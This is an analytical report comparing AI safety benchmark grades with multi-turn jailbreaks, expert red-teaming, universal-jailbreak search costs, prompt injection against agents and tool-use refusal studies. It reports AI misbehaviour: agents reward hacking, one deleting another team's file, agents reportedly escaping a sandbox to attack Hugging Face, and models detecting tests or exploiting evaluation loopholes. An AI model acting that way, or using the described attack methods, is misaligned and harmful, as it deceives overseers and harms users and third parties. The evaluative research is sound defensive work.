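The gap between the two tests isolates the effect of conversation only if both tests made the same requests. Cisco states that every model faced the same prompt banks, which makes the models comparable within each test, but the requests could still differ between tests. Cisco's leaderboard sorts single prompts into 21 broad content types and multi-turn attacks into 96 narrower topics, which suggests that the testers didn't match them. If one test used easier requests, that would explain part of the gap.

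Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-prompt attacks against the Nova models, so the testers must have used weaker attacks in the conversations or made requests that these models refuse more reliably. An attacker in a conversation can always open with a single-prompt attack and continue only if it fails. With the same requests and the best available attacks, conversations should therefore succeed at least as often as single prompts. Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn attack success rate of 7.89 percent is not good evidence that it would resist a patient attacker, who could start with the kind of single prompt that worked 34 percent of the time.

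For the other models, part of the rise may come from the attacker having more tries. The next table shows how often at least one of five independent prompts would succeed against six of the models, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is the single-prompt success rate. Five is arbitrary, since Cisco doesn't report how many tries the attacker had in a typical attack.

| Model | One prompt (%) | At least one of five prompts, calculated (%) | Multi-turn attack (%) |
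|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 10.5 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 21.6 | 23.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 13.0 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 63.2 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 87.6 | 88.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 74.6 | 43.47 |

For three of the six models, five separate prompts would work almost as well as a conversation. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case where conversation seems to add more. The calculation overstates how well separate prompts would work, because real attempts are not independent. Cisco's study has no control group in which a single-prompt attacker gets as many tries as a conversational one, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the attacker adapting.

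Repeated tries can greatly raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 times, with settings that made its answers vary widely. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. Earlier researchers sent each prompt once and reported 31 percent, though they used a different judge.

Cisco also calculates its success rate per attack, not per conversation, and each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks. The published rate for GPT-5.4 is therefore compatible with very different shares of conversations containing a success. The share would be about 25 percent if the successful attacks were concentrated in a few conversations, and about 74 percent if attacks succeeded independently.

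Cisco took its success labels from an existing testing pipeline and did not recheck them for the study. The report gives neither the labels' error rates nor the share of the labelling done by people. A judge that raises more false alarms on long conversations than on single answers would widen the measured gap between them, just as a poor judge can inflate MLCommons' Resilience Gap.

A buyer will probably also see different levels in a finished product, because Cisco, unlike MLCommons, tested the models without added filters. However, Sambamoorthy and colleagues note that some cloud providers have built-in filters that customers can't switch off. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

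Cisco sells such guardrails, so it gains if readers conclude that models can't protect themselves. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that security must "move outside the model" and mentions its product AI Defense. This commercial interest is a reason to want a replication, particularly since the study leaves the matching of requests unclear. But Cisco also published the Nova results, which don't fit the claim that conversation always makes things worse.

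### Independent comparisons

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a higher Spearman correlation, 0.732 (p = 0.0045), between the single-turn and multi-turn safety scores of 13 open-weight models. The researchers, from three universities in China, gave the models 715 single-message items and 100 four-turn conversations. The same judge model scored both on a scale from −2 (clearly enables the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful).

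The user's four messages in their conversations were fixed in advance, so the test measured whether a model keeps track of a developing risk. The conversations were not jailbreaks and did not test whether a model withstands a user who adapts to its replies. The two sets also contained different items. If such adaptation is part of why model rankings change, we would expect the higher correlation, but with 13 and 15 models the difference between 0.73 and 0.5 could easily be chance.

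Models' scores on single messages had a correlation of 0.73 with their scores in conversations, but the best model on single messages, InternLM2.5-20B, was not the best in conversations. GLM-4-32B had the best average in conversations, yet it got negative scores in six of the ten where the user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy.

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared matched requests and found that some categories that looked safe in single prompts were far more dangerous in conversations. They kept conversations that had succeeded against a set of test models, so their success rates don't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

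Cisco's earlier study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), tested eight open-weight models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and they succeeded 92.78 percent of the time against Mistral Large-2. This agrees with the results for most of the closed models, but Cisco ran both studies, so they are not independent.

*M2S* condensed successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which often worked as well as the original conversations and sometimes better. In those cases, the conversation helped the attacker find the attack but wasn't needed to repeat it. A single-prompt benchmark that included condensed attacks could therefore catch some of the weaknesses that multi-turn jailbreaks exploit. It would still miss attacks that nobody had yet discovered, or that worked only against one product.

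None of these studies compared models' AILuminate grades with their multi-turn results. Such a comparison would be easy to start, because Cisco's leaderboard gives multi-turn results for at least six of the 15 systems that MLCommons graded in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Until someone does it, the case against relying on AILuminate to predict behaviour in a conversation rests on evidence from other single-prompt tests.

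### What a standard conversation test would need

Defenders of single-prompt benchmarks, including MLCommons, reply that conversations are harder to reproduce. *MT-JailBench* (2026) supports this concern, pointing out that one attack method may beat another because it writes better prompts, chooses better when to retry, or simply has a larger search budget. The number of turns and the choice of judge also affect the results.

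Fixed conversations would remove much of this variation. Wang and colleagues sent every model the same four messages, which any tester could repeat. But a fixed script can't adapt to a refusal, so it leaves out one of a real attacker's main advantages. The success rate also depends heavily on the script. Song and colleagues' collection of multi-turn attacks produced success rates up to 54 points higher than the next-best collection did against the same model.

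An adaptive test can be reproducible in a weaker sense. Two laboratories using the same attacking model under the same rules should get similar success rates over many runs, even though their conversations would differ. To estimate a rate near 25 percent to within three points, they would need about 800 independent conversations per product, far fewer than AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, though each conversation takes longer to run and judge.

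The rules would have to fix the attacking model and its version, the maximum number of turns, the number of restarts and the total computing budget. To isolate the effect of conversation, testers would also have to use the same requests in both conditions and give the single-prompt attacker an equal number of tries.

They would also need one definition of success. *TRACE* (2026), which tests a defense against multi-turn attacks, counts an attack as successful if any turn succeeds. Wang and colleagues give the whole conversation one score. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, grades only the last reply. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions in its third answer and refuses in its fourth would fail under *TRACE*'s rule but could pass under *DistressBench*'s.

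People may not agree on when a conversation goes wrong, so human labels can be unreliable. In DistressBench, clinicians' agreement was 0.64 when they graded the final reply but only about 0.03, close to chance, when they labeled the same conversations turn by turn. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how answers worsened over time. Average scores were lower on multi-turn tasks (0.685) than on single-turn tasks (0.742), but the researchers couldn't tell whether the conversations caused the drop or the multi-turn tasks were harder.

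Developers still test conversations despite these obstacles. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, for example, has separate sections for single-turn and multi-turn evaluations. The EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, both call for adversarial testing, but SiliconANGLE reports that neither specifies how many turns a test must cover. A company can therefore use a single-prompt test for compliance even if its chatbot is designed for long conversations.

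## Do grades predict what skilled attackers achieve?

A benchmark sends the same attacks to every product, while a skilled attacker picks the ones most likely to work. To learn whether benchmark results predict what skilled attackers achieve, testers have to try both kinds of attack on the same models. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 with the four flagship models on its AI Security Leaderboard. MLCommons has published no AILuminate grade for any of the four, so this section uses the results of FAR.AI's automated attacks instead.

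### Random attacks and expert attacks

Timm and colleagues started with 67 jailbreak techniques, which combine in more than 100 million ways. A program randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then specified 500 more from the same techniques, using their sense of what tends to work. FAR.AI did not tune either set to a particular model.

FAR.AI drew on 360 harmful requests to test the attacks, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked at least half the time, FAR.AI retested it on 24 others and, if it passed that round too, on all 72. An attack that passed the 75 percent threshold in at least one area in the last round counted as a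 universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Requests answered with no attack (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone drawing from the random set would need to try about 16 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One or two attacks from the expert's set would usually be enough.

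The last column shows results without attacks, which alone would have revealed little about how well the models resist skilled attackers. FAR.AI sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave the harmful material. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one request, yet 231 expert attacks were universal against Gemini and none against Sol. Under the grade boundaries in MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark, even Grok's 4.2 percent would rate as Very Good. FAR.AI's requests differ from AILuminate's, so these aren't the grades the models would get on AILuminate, but a similar tie could easily occur there.

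An answer counted as a success only if three automated evaluators all classified it as one. On 600 answers labeled by people, the evaluators counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the successes. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, which is the opposite of the problem with MLCommons' judges.

### What the dollar figures mean

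FAR.AI also estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for each of the other two models.

The first two figures are simple averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be close variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore worked out a second estimate, for an attacker who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable:

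cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack tested × attacks tested before a success × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker screens each attack on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The results by area are:

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
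| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The choice of method affects which of Grok's areas looks weakest, as well as the dollar amounts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest area. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive to break of the four areas in which random search broke Grok. Gemini still costs more to break than Grok in each of those areas, and the order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

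FAR.AI had no successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to average, so it calculated a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share of universal jailbreaks among all possible combinations could be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker would test about 334 attacks on average before finding one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200.

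The bound applies to the average cost, so Timm and colleagues overstate it when they write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount if a universal jailbreak exists. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker who stopped after spending $1,420 would have about a 10 percent chance of success.

The bound also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run 2,000 random attacks without a success, the bound would have been roughly twice as high for the same model. It also does not distinguish between the two strongest models, because FAR.AI gives both the same $14,200 in all five areas. Grok and Gemini have the same bound in biology.

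The bound also assumes that the attacker searches FAR.AI's collection at random with FAR.AI's tools. It doesn't estimate the cost of any other method, so "more than $14,000" applies only to breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with this kind of search.

### Weak points found, levels missed

Timm and colleagues compared how often the random and expert attacks succeeded in each area for the two models that broke. Across the ten model-area pairs, the two sets of success rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, so expert attacks nearly always did best in the areas where random attacks did best. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding different ones.

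On this evidence, an automated test can show a developer where to look for weaknesses, but it badly understates what an expert could do with them. The share of universal attacks rose 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini, so no fixed multiplier would convert the automated result into the expert's.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the ten pairs come from only two models. If every Grok area scored worse than every Gemini area on both tests, the correlation would average 0.76 even if the order of the areas within each model were random. The real results were probably less clear-cut, since both models held up well in biology. But much of the agreement could come from Grok being weaker than Gemini and both models defending biology better than other areas. Both facts would be useful to a buyer, but they don't show that a cheap test can rank, say, chemical against cyber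 safeguards within one product.

The expert also worked from the same 67 techniques as the program, so both tests would miss any weakness that none of those techniques exploits. One person specified all 500 attacks and had to spread them evenly over the main types. A different expert, free to concentrate on whatever worked best, might have found other weaknesses.

Part of biology's good result may come from the evaluators, which missed a third of the biological successes in the human-labeled sample. If they missed a third for every attack, even an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar. The miss rate can't have been that uniform, because ten expert attacks cleared the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks is weaker evidence than finding no cyber jailbreaks, because the evaluators missed only 11 percent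 of cyber successes. Real defenses clearly contributed too. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80 percent of plain biological requests before the model produced any answer, but blocked no plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks.

Testers found no equivalent of those ten attacks for Grok 4.5, so its developer had evidently improved the model's biological safeguards. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, so a single grade for the whole product would have hidden the improvement.

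A second ranking agrees with FAR.AI's about the top and bottom. The security vendor F5 tested a larger group of models and ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026). These rankings change quickly, and on a later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High was third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

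### Attackers who adapt

The adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out matter most for the models that did best. Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to stall against the most robust models, while adaptive ones can still work. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) supports this with automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and adaptive attacks made up most of the successes.

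FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either of those models. The study counted successes on individual requests, so it does not contradict FAR.AI's result. But it suggests that a model can still fail after a test made up of fixed attacks stops finding failures.

### Expert hours as a measure

Government testers often report how long an expert needs to break a system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), draws on two years of testing up to late 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

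The effort needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack, about 40 times the effort.

Progress was uneven. Davies (2025), who works at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much each company invested in its defenses.

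The time experts need to find a jailbreak is closer to what a security team wants to know than a violation rate is, but it is a noisy measure. If experts find jailbreaks at random moments and at a constant average rate, the times for two equally secure systems, each broken once, will differ by a factor of 39 or more in one comparison out of 20. A 40-fold difference is therefore barely statistically significant. The institute's result is more convincing than the times alone because it explained that a known weakness was no longer enough for a jailbreak. To detect a threefold difference, the institute would need several teams to test each system independently.

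In 2026, government testers examined three models or families in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Their results differed widely:

| Model | FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks | Expert testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No universal jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreak, developed in six hours |
| GPT-5.6 (FAR.AI tested Sol) | No universal jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours |
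| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | None as of June 30, after thousands of hours |

The UK institute broke both OpenAI models. The GPT-5.5 result is from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the GPT-5.6 results are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic adds together the hours spent by the US government, the UK institute, private testers and its own staff.

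The same clean result from FAR.AI thus fit both a model that experts could break in an afternoon and one they had failed to break in thousands of hours. If Anthropic's total was at least 2,000 hours and the testers were about equally skilled, the reasoning behind FAR.AI's lower bound implies that breaking Claude Fable 5 would take more than roughly 670 hours on average. That is about a hundred times what GPT-5.5 took, a difference FAR.AI's leaderboard could not have detected.

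Timing may explain part of the contrast. Before launching GPT-5.6 on July 9, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported. FAR.AI tested Sol the following week, so it may have faced better defenses than the institute did, although the institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI also gave the UK testers access to the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that similar access let government testers refine their attacks instead of searching blindly. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer without it. But a criminal group or a state can spend months on the problem, and it won't report what it finds.

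Automated searches can also be much larger than FAR.AI's. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. Initially, the attack got past all the safeguards and completed the task 10 percent of the time. After OpenAI strengthened the defenses, the same attack never succeeded. That result covers only one attack, and the UK institute's results show that a buyer could infer little from it about the next one.

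### Bounties and disputed jailbreaks

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, could in principle check a grade against many more attackers than a government can employ. But their results are hard to compare with a benchmark's because people don't agree on what to count.

In June 2026, the bounty operator 0DIN already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5, according to its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. At the end of that month, Anthropic stated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. Both claims can be true, since 0DIN did not require its jailbreaks to be universal. Each company also has an interest in its own way of counting, because 0DIN sells access to what its researchers find and Anthropic sells the model.

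Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests it blocks only as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. In June, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that Anthropic considers minor. The researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

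Some reported jailbreaks turn out to be unfounded when checked. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek describes a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

A count of universal jailbreaks has a similar gap, because it measures how widely an attack works but not how much a skilled attacker gains from it. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help someone cause harm. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks starts with what the attacker gains. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if the attacker could get the same result from widely available tools, however many requests it unlocks. A jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell software flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious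 in 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Many jailbreak findings never become public. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave describe nondisclosure agreements that keep researchers from publishing, and they say developers have reason to play down the findings they receive. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave leads FAR.AI, so both have a stake in changing the rules. If they are right, a model with few published jailbreaks may be secure, or its developer may have stricter agreements.

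## Do grades for chat carry over to agents?

Companies increasingly connect language models to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. A model that can use tools to carry out a task is called an agent. AILuminate grades only what a model writes.

A model with tools can do harm without writing anything objectionable. For example, a bank's agent could send a customer's money to a criminal and report only that it had made the transfer, and a judge who read the reply would find nothing wrong.

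Hostile instructions can also come from someone other than the user. If an agent reads a web page or a file, whoever wrote it can insert instructions for the agent, a method known as indirect prompt injection. The user is then the victim, so a model's tendency to refuse malicious users may not help.

An attacker can split a harmful task for an agent into steps that each look harmless, as in a conversation. Someone could steal a customer list by asking an agent to export it, then compress the file, then upload it to an outside server.

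MLCommons leaves out all three by design, because it grades single text answers and excludes instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs. A chat grade could still help people choose an agent if models that reliably refuse harmful requests in chat also do so when using tools.

### The same requests with and without tools

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether grades for chat carry over to agents, using open-weight models. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) tested eight models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that pairs each task with the tools an agent would need. The models received the tasks first as ordinary chat, then again with the tools and an instruction to use them.

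| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |

Every model refused less often with tools than in chat. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B refused at almost the same rate in chat, but with tools Gemma refused two-thirds of the tasks and Llama refused fewer than a tenth. MLCommons gave Llama 3.1 8B a grade of Good in 2024.

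The Spearman correlation between the two columns is about 0.24. In 17 of the 28 possible pairs, the model that refused more in chat also refused more with tools, compared with 14 expected by chance on average. With only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or even negative.

The chat test was also close to saturated, since seven of the eight models refused at least 89 percent of the tasks. A harder chat test might better predict how models behave when they have tools.

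For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and adapted each one for chat and for tool use. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. The last column in the table is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all requests | Unsafe tool calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, requests not refused in chat |
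|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |

Here the chat refusal rate did not help in choosing between models. The model that refused more in chat made fewer unsafe calls in five of the ten pairs, no better than guessing, and the correlation was about −0.1.

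Within each model, unsafe calls were 1.2 to 2.1 times as common on requests the model had not refused in chat as on those it had refused. A developer could therefore use chat results to find the requests most likely to lead to unsafe calls, though a buyer could not use them to find the safest agent.

This evidence is thin, since the two studies together cover only 12 different models, all with open weights and none with more than 70 billion parameters. The requests were also worded differently for chat and tools, and Rodríguez and colleagues used an AI judge for chat answers but a program for tool calls, so some of the drop in refusals may come from the measurement. They cite earlier paired tests by Kumar and colleagues (2025) and by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), which found weaker refusal with tools in frontier models too. The drop therefore seems better supported than the finding that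 chat results are a poor guide to how models rank with tools.

### Why refusals weaken

Rodríguez and colleagues also showed models the tools but told them to reply in ordinary prose. Refusals still fell in all eight models, and showing the tools accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the total drop. When no tools were available, a system prompt that encouraged tool use had little consistent effect.

The models' internal activity still reflected whether a request was harmful, but with tools they refused only when that signal was stronger. Refusal rates with and without tools differed most, by 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of requests that looked least harmful by this measure. If larger models behave the same way, an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps would be exploiting an agent where its refusals are weakest.

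Refusals were also easier to break when models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues ran the same automated attack on requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded within 40 steps every time with tools and never in chat. It worked more often with tools on all seven models they attacked, so a good jailbreak grade for chat may not carry over to agents either.

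Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal weakened in four of their five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tools. Developers can't yet simply transfer a model's caution in chat to its tool use.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

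Neither study tested injected instructions. Most large tests of attacks on agents since AgentHarm have been competitions. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 harmful behaviors. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4 percent) succeeded.

Andy Zou of Gray Swan extends to agents the common complaint that fixed benchmarks give false assurance. His *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a 100 percent attack success rate from the company's competitions, but only one violation in every 25 chats. The 100 percent must therefore be the share of targets that somebody eventually broke, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

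A later competition, with results published in March 2026, focused on injected instructions, with attackers trying to take over an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the UK and US government institutes helped write the accompanying paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

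NIST reports that attacks that worked against more robust models tended to work against weaker ones, but not the reverse. This suggests that models have a rough order of resistance to injection, which a benchmark could measure.

Risk depends heavily on how injected instructions reach the agent. *LivePI*, a 2026 benchmark of such instructions, found overall success rates between 10.7 and 29.6 percent for five recent models, but the rate reached 100 percent when the instructions arrived through a group chat. A company whose agent reads group chats would learn little from the overall rate.

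### Gray Swan's agent results

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, has 17 benchmarks for chatbots and agents. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan has run it on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

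The user in these tests is honest, so they measure harm that nobody requested rather than misuse. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests can't detect behavior like this.

| Models | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
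|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (lowest) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (highest) | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. At least nine of the 16 closed models did better than every open-weight model, but the two worst models were closed. This result doesn't fit the headline of Whitehead's report on the tracker, in which open models are "faring worst".

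Three of the newest models have results for both reward hacking and chat-based misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, the same order as in Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests. But three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The difference between Astra and Sol is also much smaller than the uncertainty in these figures, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

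The models rank differently on resisting injected instructions. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at this, although they trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on reward hacking. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might therefore prefer a different model than a company worried mainly about its agent cutting corners.

Faisal gives Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL a failure rate on injection of 94.3 percent "of 15 attempts", which presumably means the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If the attacks were independent, each would succeed about 17 percent of the time. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November competition, which is a hint that very weak models are weak in several ways.

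Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own model did so poorly.

### What a grade for agents would need

MLCommons has a group working on an "agentic reliability evaluation standard". The group's plans include design principles, a process for building benchmarks, publications and demonstrations. As of May 2026, MLCommons' overview of AILuminate listed no finished agent benchmark and no agent grades.

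A common test would be useful, because developers report their agents' security in different ways. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that they differed on every point it examined. For example, Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK institute, along with its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation. Chatbot buyers also lacked a common test before AILuminate.

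Agents are harder to grade because each company connects different tools and writes its own instructions. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models made unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat. Under neutral instructions, the rate was 25 percent for both Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 7B. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut it to 3 percent for Gemma but only to 23 percent for Mistral, so the models' ranking depended on the deployer's instructions.

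Agent tests also cost more per result, since one run can involve many steps in a simulated workplace. Testers would need about 1,500 independent runs to estimate a cheating rate near 4 percent to within one percentage point. Repeating a few scenarios many times would not give the same precision, because a model may fail one scenario every time and never fail another.

Agents are easier to score than chat in one respect, because a program can check whether an agent made a payment without approval, without an AI judge. Gupta and colleagues' rules wrongly flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs, a far lower false-alarm rate than MLCommons' jailbreak judges had in their own evaluations. But a program can catch only the actions its developers thought to forbid.

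An agent can score well by doing very little, just as a chatbot can by refusing everything. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls among Gupta and colleagues' five models because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests. Every call it made on those requests was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

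### Should a model that fails in chat get tools?

Defenders of chat grades can again argue that the grades are useful as a minimum standard, even if they don't rank agents. If a model helps with fraud when someone simply asks, a company has good reason not to give it access to a payment system.

The paired studies give this argument some support. The model that refused least in chat ranked sixth of eight with tools in one study and fourth of five in the other, so a rule excluding the worst chatbots would have kept out two poor agents. But it would have allowed the worst agent in each study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, which refused 94 and 75 percent of harmful requests in chat.

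A poor chat result doesn't prove that an agent will do damage. Mistral 7B failed to refuse 57 percent of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on only 35 percent. Gemma 3 27B and Command R 7B showed the same pattern, partly because models often called no tool. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on this inaction for protection, because a more capable version might use its tools more readily.

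A ban on all tools also fails to account for how much the tools differ. A model that has a poor chat grade but can only look up opening hours may be less dangerous than a well-graded model that can move money.

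## Do grades track misuse in the world?

If grades predict harm, successful misuse should be less common with well-graded products than with poorly graded ones. AILuminate's published results contain no records of misuse, so they can't be used to check this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but they found only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

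They also warn that testing before release has become harder. More models can now tell a test from real use, and more of them exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

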